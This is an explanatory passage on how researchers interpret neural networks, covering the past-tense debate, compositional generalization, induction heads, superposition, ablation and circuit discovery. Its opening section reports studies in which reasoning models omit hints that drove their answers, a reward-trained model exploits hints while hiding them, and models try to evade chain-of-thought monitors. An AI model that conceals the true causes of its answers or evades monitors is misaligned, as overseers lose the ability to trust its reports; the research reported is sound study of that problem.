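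Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer and a piece of grading code that contained the answer. The researchers picked out the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using the hint, and corrected the scores for switches that could have happened by chance.

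Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were typically longer than the faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. The team also trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

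This is strong evidence that written reasoning can omit a cause, because the experimenters controlled the cause. It does not show that the reasoning is useless. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, made the hints harder to use, so the models had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then revealed what the models were doing. Both experiments tested models from 2025, and the rates may be different for newer ones.

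Such an omission does little harm in a proof of a theorem, because Lean can check the proof regardless of how the model arrived at it. Most medical diagnoses and loan decisions have no such checker. If a model gives a plausible reason for refusing a loan, an investigator can change one detail of the application at a time and see whether the decision changes. That can expose a cause the model left out, but only if the investigator thinks to test it.

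## Does rule-like behaviour show that there are rules inside?

Children learning English often say "came" correctly at first, then switch to "comed" or "camed", and later go back to "came". They have probably never heard an adult say "comed". During the middle stage they can also form the past tense of invented verbs. In 1958 Jean Berko found that children taught the verb "rick" would say that someone "ricked" yesterday. Linguists took this as strong evidence that children learn a rule, "add -ed", and follow it without being able to state it.

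Rumelhart and McClelland offered a different explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), where they compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the cells' regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the rule isn't stated anywhere in the hive. To show that the past tense could work the same way, they trained a network to produce it. The network is long out of date, but people still argue about language models in much the same terms.

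### A network that learned the past tense

Verbs vary in length, but the network had a fixed number of units. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the start and end of the word as sounds. "Came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible groups, too many for the computers of the time, so each unit stood for a broader category of groups, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. The network had 460 input units for the verb's basic form, or stem, and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights. The network had no hidden units, and Rumelhart and McClelland trained it with a version of Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure.

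A small network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how such a system can pass through the child's three stages. Each input pattern had three active units: one from units 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. For regular patterns, the correct output kept the first two units and swapped 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 patterns was 1-4-7, which had to stay the same.

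The miniature first trained on only the exception and one regular pattern, and learned both about equally well. It then trained on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was wrongly swapping the last unit of the exception too, because the other 17 patterns all pushed the weights in that direction. Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, they no longer changed the weights much, and the corrections from the exception could build up. After 500 rounds it was right nearly every time.

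Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 verbs 190 times. Soon after the new verbs were added, the network produced forms like "comed" more strongly than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs, and it continued to do so for about 20 passes through the list. By the end, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

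The more important test was on 86 verbs that the network had never seen, 72 of them regular. The network often gave several candidates for a verb, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and its designers counted any candidate above 0.2 as a response. By this standard, the correct form was among the responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. The network's answers also included "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", so it had picked up some of the patterns among irregular verbs.

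### Counting the mistakes

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), counted the same results more strictly. The network gave only the correct form for 48 of the 72 regular verbs, and they treated the other 24 as failures. It gave no response above the threshold for six verbs, including "jump" and "soak". It produced both "mailed" and "membled" for "mail", and both "toured" and "toureder" for "tour". Pinker and Prince judged 20 of the 24 failures serious, meaning that people would not be expected to make such errors.

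The network succeeded on 83% of the regular verbs by the lenient count and 67% by the strict one. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children also make mistakes, and in Berko's experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. But children grow into adults who never fail to produce a past tense for "soak", whereas the network had already finished its training. The strict count is therefore the right one for judging the network as a model of what adults know.

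Pinker and Prince traced many of the failures to the lack of a variable. In the rule "add -ed to the stem", the word "stem" stands for any verb, whatever it sounds like. The network had learned only links between particular sounds, so it could fail on verbs that sounded too unlike those in its training. The coding in groups of three also lost information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. Both words contain the same groups of three sounds, so the network could not have distinguished them.

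They also objected to the training schedule. The share of regular verbs in the network's training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when it started making childlike mistakes, but in records of four children's speech, regular verbs made up roughly half of the verbs at every stage. A jump in regular forms also doesn't explain children's mistakes with plurals. Very few English nouns have irregular plurals, so children never go through a period when irregular plurals dominate, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots". So the network made the same kinds of mistakes as children, but probably for a different reason.

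The critique also weakened the original argument for rules. Pinker and Prince sketched a program that forms a possible rule from each verb it receives, strengthens that rule when another verb fits it, and lets the possible rules compete. Such a program can also get an irregular verb right and later get it wrong, once "add -ed" has become strong enough. They offered it to show that some of the network's successes did not depend on its being a network. But if a program with rules and a network without them can both produce "comed", a child's use of the word doesn't show which one the child resembles.

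### Better networks, same dispute

MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered the critics by building a new network with backpropagation, more verbs and a different way of coding sounds. Others looked for evidence that would distinguish the two theories. McClelland and Patterson argued that if people have a rule that applies to all stems alike, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, whereas a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both. They concluded that the evidence favored the network on all three points. This counts against a single all-or-nothing rule, but less clearly against rules that compete and gain strength over time. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it was unclear who had won.

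In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Kirov and Cotterell tried again with a type of network developed for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time, then produces the past tense in the same way, using the relevant parts of the verb at each step. It can therefore handle words of any length and distinguish "algal" from "algalgal". They reported that these networks solve the past-tense task almost perfectly, and that this resolves most of the criticisms from 1988.

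Rule-like behaviour certainly answers the criticism that networks can't do the task. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately avoided asking whether their network uses rules, and were willing to call any system that picks up predictable patterns "rule-governed". Pinker and Prince had proposed that people form regular verbs by rule and look up irregular ones in memory. Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether their network had two such routes, because they could not interpret its internal computations.

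Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater replied in 2019 that the network was not a good model of people. They trained it many times from different random starting weights and compared its answers for invented verbs with people's. Agreement varied considerably between training runs. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as one participant, the network fitted the human data less well than an older rule-based program. A network can therefore learn the past tense very accurately and still generalize differently from speakers of the language.

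### Practice in combining words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge in a 2023 Nature article. A network trained on one language often fails to combine its words in new ways, so Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages to give it practice at making new combinations.

Each language has four words for colored discs and three words for operations on the discs. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "kiki" a blue one. If "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" means three green ones, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue ones.

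During training, the network receives a set of examples and a question as one long string, and has to produce the right discs. The words change their meanings from one language to the next, so memorizing that "dax" is red doesn't help. To reduce its error, the network has to become good at working out meanings from the examples in the string. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network has to learn any new language through its activations alone, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt. Learning how to learn in this way is a form of meta-learning.

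The test languages used three operations, which are easier to follow with English names than with the nonsense words in the experiment:

- "Red thrice" means red, red, red.
- "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red.
- "Red after blue" means blue, red.

One color word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the questions then combined it with the operations. This is like testing whether someone who has learned a new name can immediately use it anywhere in a sentence.

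Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of test to people with no special practice. People gave the exact right answer about four times out of five, and the network did about as well. Lake and Baroni also trained some versions of the network on people's answers or on typical human mistakes, and these versions imitated people closely. Goodale and Mascarenhas do not find that surprising, since the task and the type of language were the same in training and testing.

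### What happened with 100 new strings

In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas published tests of the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They used Lake and Baroni's own code to make 100 new questions, kept the examples the same, and tried every way of assigning words to colors. A systematic learner should do equally well whichever word means red. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

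They examined one failure, of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the color the examples showed only by itself. The part following "after" comes first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, then red, blue, red. The network could answer "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure, but it gave the intended answer to the version with red in only 46% of cases. Also accepting an answer it gave by grouping the words differently would raise the score to 70%. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised the two figures to 64% and 86%.

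Accuracy also depended on which color was held out. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62% of the time for green and 16% for yellow, although nothing in the language makes yellow harder than green. A program with the rule "x surround y means x, y, x" could not have this problem, because the rule does not mention colors.

The network also depended heavily on the lengths in its training, where every operation produced between two and eight discs. It could learn from examples that a word meant "repeat" any number of times from two to eight, though it did worse on the longer ones, which had been rarer in training. It could not learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which only requires leaving the disc as it is. Outside this range, it even failed to copy an answer that was already in the examples. Limited memory might explain the failure at nine, but not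 at one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it could not reliably handle four, although its training included three and five.

These failures are good evidence that the network did not learn general rules. How people would compare is less clear, because nobody tested them on the new strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can repeat a color three or five times but not four. But some of the longer combinations might confuse people too, so the result of 51, 24 and 25 should be compared with human scores on the same strings.

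The paper's conclusion that current networks of a general design do not behave systematically is broader than its experiments support. The experiments tested small networks that can't learn any word outside a fixed vocabulary. The paper also cites GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task as a sign that broad training is not enough, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

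### Symbols as a description of the problem

Lake also co-wrote *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which makes a broader argument about what such behaviour can prove. It begins with three abilities that researchers have long cited as evidence for symbols in the mind: people combine familiar ideas in new ways, can produce an unlimited number of new sentences, and learn from very few examples. Neural networks now do all of this to a considerable degree, so these abilities no longer show, by themselves, that the human mind uses symbols in a way that networks do not.

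In a study of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences the model wrote had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data, and they mostly obeyed the rules of grammar. Later models could write a proof, in the style of Shakespeare, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have come up in training.

Learning from few examples depends on what the learner assumes. Suppose people are told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. One person might think of counting and answer "3,4 -> 5", while another might look for a string that shares characters with the example and answer "3,4 -> 3". Psychologists call such assumptions inductive biases. Until recently, only models with built-in symbols had biases like people's, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that meta-learning can give an ordinary neural network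 such biases too.

They also want researchers to judge networks by the same standard as people. For instance, knowledge of the world interferes when either people or language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. A perfect symbolic reasoner would not have this problem, so in this respect it would be a worse model of people than a network.

Griffiths and colleagues use Marr's levels of analysis to suggest a compromise. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve (the computational level), while networks may give a better account of the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level).

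They caution that the networks learned from natural language, computer code and mathematics, which all have symbolic structure, and that this training seems to be critical. People made most of this material, so the networks may have acquired from people the abilities that the argument is meant to explain without symbols. Large language models are also trained on trillions of words, while children need about 10 to 100 million by common estimates. Networks trained on what a child sees and hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. The success of language models therefore shows that a network can acquire these abilities from a huge amount of symbolic data, but not that a child's brain acquires them without some built-in help.

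Griffiths and colleagues repeatedly cite Lake and Baroni's network as evidence that practice makes networks compositional, so Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests, which came out ten months later, weaken that part of their case. The rest survives because it relies mainly on large language models. But the case only removes an argument for symbolic procedures in the mind, without giving an argument against them. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a network might produce these behaviors by running something like a symbol system inside, and the only way to find out is to examine the network's internal workings.

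### Copying by position: induction heads

Today's language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pick out the earlier tokens relevant to each token and use some information from them to revise its list. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives the example of the word "bat", whose list may at first contain features of both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier, attention can remove the animal features.

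This has something in common with the list processing that Newell and Simon thought made symbols possible, in which one item leads the machine to the place where another is stored. The clearest example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the nonsense words "blorp quen", and much later "blorp" appears again. The model can predict "quen" as follows:

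1. An attention head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token just before it. The numbers for "quen" now include the fact that "blorp" came before.
2. At the second "blorp", an induction head in a later layer searches for a token that has "blorp" before it. It finds "quen".
3. The induction head copies "quen" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it next.

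In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tested for induction heads by giving models random sequences of tokens and then repeating them. The model could not have memorized these sequences, so it had to use the first copy to predict the second. They found that induction heads form during a short period of training in which models suddenly get much better at using earlier text. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

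An induction head acts like the rule "if A was followed by B, and A comes again, predict B". It works for a huge range of tokens, so A and B are very much like variables. Pinker and Prince found that the past-tense network lacked variables, but here something very like them arose from training. However, the head in this example only matches and copies words, and cannot represent that two different words play the same role.

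### Heads that track roles

Yukang Yang and colleagues, including Griffiths's co-author Taylor Webb, reported in 2025 that language models can also represent roles. They gave models short puzzles about patterns of repetition. In "la li la, go ti go, wo fe", for example, the next word should be "wo", because each group has the pattern A-B-A. If the first two groups were "la li li" and "go ti ti", the pattern would be A-B-B and the answer would be "fe".

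An ordinary induction head can't solve this, since neither "wo" nor "fe" has appeared before. The researchers found three sets of attention heads that together could:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each group and represent each word's role. The first and third words in "la li la" match, so both get the role A, and "li" gets the role B.
2. Heads in the middle layers work like induction heads, but on the roles instead of the words. After two groups of A-B-A, they predict that A comes next.
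3. Heads in the later layers look up which word has the role A in the current group and make the model more likely to say it.

In the main test, the researchers ran a model on a prompt with one pattern, copied the output of particular heads, and inserted it while the model processed a prompt with the other pattern. If those heads represent the role, the model's answer should shift accordingly, and it did. The researchers also checked that the first set of heads produced similar activations for different words in the same role. Switching off the heads they had identified made the model worse at the puzzles.

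This is much better evidence for symbols than correct answers alone. Fodor and McLaughlin had objected that the parts of Smolensky's tensor products existed only in the mathematician's analysis and could not cause anything. Here, changing the activations that represent a role changes the answer. Griffiths and colleagues describe a similar finding for operations. Researchers take a pattern of activation from a model that has just been given a few pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and add it to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated text. The model then tends to give opposites even though the new text contains no examples, so the pattern works rather like a symbol for the instruction "give the opposite".

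But these mechanisms may be narrower than the rules that describe them. In one well-known case, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Induction heads work with other heads that detect and suppress the repeated name. Griffiths and colleagues note that this mechanism breaks when the sentence structure changes slightly. Someone who understands giving doesn't have that problem. Yang and colleagues' puzzles have just two patterns and very little grammar, so they can't show whether models keep track of roles equally well in ordinary sentences.

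### What would settle the matter

Tests with rules far from the training data would help, since Lake and Baroni's network looked systematic but failed when it had to repeat a disc nine times. Researchers could look up exactly what that network was trained on. Nobody can do this by hand for a model trained on trillions of words, so the rules have to be new. Using random words is a start, but the model may have encountered the same rule many times in training with other words. A better test would use a new kind of operation and vary its length and structure separately, to find where the model stops following it.

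Researchers should test people on the same items under similar conditions, including the 25 strings that Lake and Baroni's network never got right. If people also fail on many of these strings, Fodor and Pylyshyn overestimated how systematic people are, and the network may be a better model of people than it now appears. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing mistakes, reaction times and uncertainty as well as scores. The past-tense debate gives a good reason to do so. Kirov and Cotterell's network was very accurate, but with invented verbs it did not generalize to the same extent or in the same way as people.

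Neither comparison can replace experiments on the inside of a network. *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks* reports that in 2001 Marcus thought networks trained in the usual way could never learn to bind a variable to a value. Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière tested this in 2025 by training a small transformer on programs with lines like "a = 5" and "b = a", and asking it for the value of one variable. It learned to follow chains of up to four such steps. By changing its activations, they found that it stored values at particular places and used attention heads to fetch them. Marcus's prediction was wrong for this task, although the network was trained only on symbolic programs.

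The next step would be to run such experiments on cases where a model fails. People who know a rule can still make mistakes when they are tired or a sentence is too long, and a network might have a rule and fail to use it for similar reasons. Suppose a researcher finds the activations that represent "the one who gives" in simple sentences. If those activations still pick out the right person in a sentence that the model misunderstands, the error must arise later. If they are missing or pick out the wrong person whenever the wording is unusual, the model has a method for common sentences rather than a rule about giving.

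## Why can behaviour not simply be read off the neurons?

Researchers can run these experiments because they can inspect every part of an artificial network. A neuroscientist can record only some of the cells in a living brain, but anyone with a copy of a language model can list every weight and, for any prompt, every activation. They can then calculate the output from these numbers. Yet *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who said they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behavior they saw.

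### Calculating, predicting and understanding

Calculating an output means working through the arithmetic for one input. Predicting a network's behaviour means saying what it will do with many inputs, including ones nobody has tried. Understanding the network means knowing why it behaves that way, well enough to say what would happen if something about the network were different.

The door network has only four cases, so we can quickly calculate its output for all of them. The resulting table doesn't show how the network would behave if it were changed, but someone who knows that h2 means "both" can predict part of this without any arithmetic: cutting h2's connection to the output would leave a network that computes "at least one".

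Nobody can calculate a language model's response to every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testing a sample helps only if the untested prompts are similar to the tested ones. Predicting a model's behaviour also doesn't require understanding its internals, since researchers foresaw the kind of counting mistakes GPT-4 would make without knowing how it counts.

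### Weak emergence

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called behavior weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. One of his examples was the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on. One pattern of five squares changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules completely determine this, but people learned it by running the game.

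A language model's answers seem to fit this description, since the usual way to find out what they will be is to run the model. Havlík goes further and argues that the abilities of such models can't be derived analytically from the activity of their neurons. Part of his evidence is that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect training as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. This helps explain why nobody can predict exactly which network training will produce, but it doesn't show that the finished network is impossible to analyze.

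It is also hard to establish that simulation is the only way, because there may be a shortcut that nobody has found. Humphreys, in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, describes how the inner layers of early image networks seemed opaque until researchers mapped their activity back onto pixels. The first layer turned out to represent edges, and the next represented combinations of edges. Humphreys thought this undermined the impression that anything was emerging, although he wasn't sure how much of the picture came from the mapping itself. Weak emergence is therefore partly a statement about what people can currently work out. (Whether networks also follow new laws at a larger scale is a separate question.)

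### Too many combinations

Suppose a researcher tries to find out what a network's units do by switching them off. With 1,000 units, there are 1,000 ways to switch off one, 499,500 ways to switch off two, and 166,167,000 ways to switch off three. In total, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of units to switch off. Even in networks with only two small hidden layers, Méloux and colleagues had to restrict one of their searches to circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

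The number of combinations would not matter if the effects added up. They do in a linear network, where each layer only multiplies and adds. One layer can then replace any number of layers, and the effect of changing two inputs is the sum of the two separate effects. But a linear network can't compute exclusive-or. In the door network, opening the back door changes the answer from no to yes if the front door is shut, and from yes to no if it is open, so the back door has no fixed effect that one could look up in a list.

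In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 70 billion parameters (mostly weights). They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched off the top-ranked ones one after another. When they asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron off, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

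Someone who tested only the first two neurons would badly underestimate the damage from losing all three. Without these neurons the model loses its general ability to use language, so the result doesn't mean that they store the capital of France. The number of neurons that must be removed to disable a model also varies. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that five were enough for one model that handles both pictures and text, while another required at least 1,200.

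### Three features in two dimensions

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One possible reason is that a network can store more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition and study it in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

Take a network with two units and three features to store, A, B and C. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

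- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations are the sum of the arrows for whichever features are present. To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the feature's two numbers and adds the products. If only one feature is present, its own reading is 1, and the reading for a feature whose arrow is 120 degrees away is −0.5, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The network then replaces negative readings with 0, a very common step called a ReLU.

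| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU exactly recovers any feature that occurs alone. When two are present, it recovers each as only 0.5, and when all three are present they cancel out, giving the same result as when none is. This works well only if the features rarely occur together. If they occur independently, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of cases when each is present 5% of the time, and in half of all cases when each is present half the time.

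Neither unit stands for one feature. The first responds to all three, and the second goes up for B and down for C. Someone who studied each unit separately would find both confusing, although the features are orderly.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out why the ReLU matters. In a linear network, the error is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum is the loss from leaving features out. The second, taken over every ordered pair of different features, is the loss from interference between them. If all three features have importance 1, the triangle has a loss of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of only 1, so the linear network gains nothing from the triangle. With a ReLU and one feature present at a time, negative interference adds no loss. The triangle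 then has a loss of 0, while dropping a feature still gives a loss of 1.

Trained networks behaved much as this predicts. The team gave small networks five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

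Larger networks have room for far more features. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. If the dot product of any two unit vectors can be up to ε in size, at least e^(nε²/4) of them fit. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 22,000 directions can all be within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another. In 10,000 dimensions, more than 70 billion can be within 6 degrees. But a network can't use them all at once, because small amounts of interference add up when many features are present.

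The features in these experiments were random numbers, but real features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference between correlated features can be useful, because much of it points the same way as the signal. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two units store two features in directions at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the units' own axes, both units respond to both features. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition real language models use. Methods such as sparse autoencoders try to recover the hidden directions, while some findings from 2026 suggest that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought.

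### Deleting the "cat neurons"

Even when a unit does have an obvious meaning, it may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on networks that classify pictures. They measured how selective each unit was for one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) ÷ (their sum)

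A unit with an average activation of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8 for selectivity. Researchers then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that read handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with damage (0.095). In networks trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons whose responses were confusing.

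In the same experiments, networks that had memorized random labels broke down after fewer units were deleted than networks trained on correct labels. The team also trained 200 networks of one design on the same pictures. The five that did best on new pictures withstood the deletion of units better than the five that did worst. A network that has learned something general therefore seems to rely less on any single unit, which makes it harder to explain one unit at a time.

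The conclusion about cat neurons needed correcting within months. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. The earlier measurements were right, but averaging across categories had obscured the unit's effect on a few of them.

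Deleting units also can't show whether a network had to develop selective ones. To test this, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos penalized selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need to learn selectivity for classes, and that it sometimes makes them worse. So one network may rely on a bed unit to recognize bedrooms even though another can recognize them without one.

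### Parts that cover for each other

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises another problem with deleting single units, which is that several may do the same job. Suppose an output fires when its inputs add up to at least 1, and two units each send it a 1. Deleting either unit leaves the output firing, so each looks useless, but deleting both stops it.

When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts often compensate, which is known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which removing one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches units off at random during training, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), many attention heads in later layers show the effect, but the repair is imperfect.

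The best-studied case is completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for producing "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one at 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers this preference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

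Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements on an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore measure each head's importance before and after removing the three main heads, and look for heads whose importance grows. This method ranked a backup above a head that was not a backup about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, it requires knowing in advance which main heads to remove.

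Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the backups are dormant at all. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, and varied the strength λ of the main signal instead of just deleting it. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. Within that range, the contribution of many later components followed a straight line:

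contribution = own + γλ

With invented values of 2 for "own" and −3 for γ, the component contributes 2 − 3 = −1 in the normal model, so it works against the right answer. When the signal disappears, it contributes 2. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it looks like a backup that has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The effect's strength also correlated with how closely the components' weights aligned with the main component's, so the intact model does contain clues about what will happen when a part is removed. However, the team chose components connected with words for "true" and "false", so counterweights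 may be less common elsewhere.

### A microprocessor as a test case

An engineer repairing a radio can consult the circuit diagram, but a trained network comes with no such plan. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much researchers can learn from data alone by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose plan is public. They simulated all 3,510 main transistors of the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

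They first disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the first picture of each game still appeared. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, which a game may or may not need while it starts, so it would be wrong to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

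The other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them controlled brightness directly. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, but the chip physically has only one. A test of which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. A statistical summary of the activity of all the transistors correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but neither explains how the chip computes.

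Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a good explanation looks like. The chip reads an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that adds or subtracts them, and stores the result. Engineers can describe each of these modules in terms of smaller circuits, then logic gates, then transistors, but none of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a microprocessor, and that starting up three games is a poor way to find out what a chip does. They say the deletions would have been much more informative if they had chosen which instructions the chip ran, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known processors contain them. The study is therefore strong evidence that complete data and standard methods aren't enough to understand the chip, but not that the chip can't be understood. Researchers who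 study language models can choose their inputs freely and test a specific idea, as Yang and colleagues did when they looked for heads that track roles, but they have to think of the right idea without a plan of the network to work from.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Some researchers hope to automate the search. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyzed how difficult this is for ordinary layered networks. One problem they studied is finding a circuit of at most a given size that by itself produces the same output as the whole network.

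Finding a small circuit within a network that gives the same output on a single input is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit can take too long. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete for a single input.

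An account of how a model handles one input may not hold for all inputs, which helps explain why a circuit often matches the model on the test examples but fails on others.

Some easier questions have quick answers. Researchers can easily find units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, which may be one reason selective neurons have received so much attention. They can also easily find a working circuit and one unit it needs in order to work. Suppose a researcher starts with the whole network, which gives the right output, and deletes units one at a time in any order. If the empty circuit gives the wrong output, some single deletion must have broken a working circuit. By repeatedly halving the range where the break could be, the researcher can find such a deletion in a network of 1,000 units with about ten tests. But the circuit may contain hundreds of units that do nothing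 useful. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automatic methods, which remove one part at a time, often find circuits of this kind.

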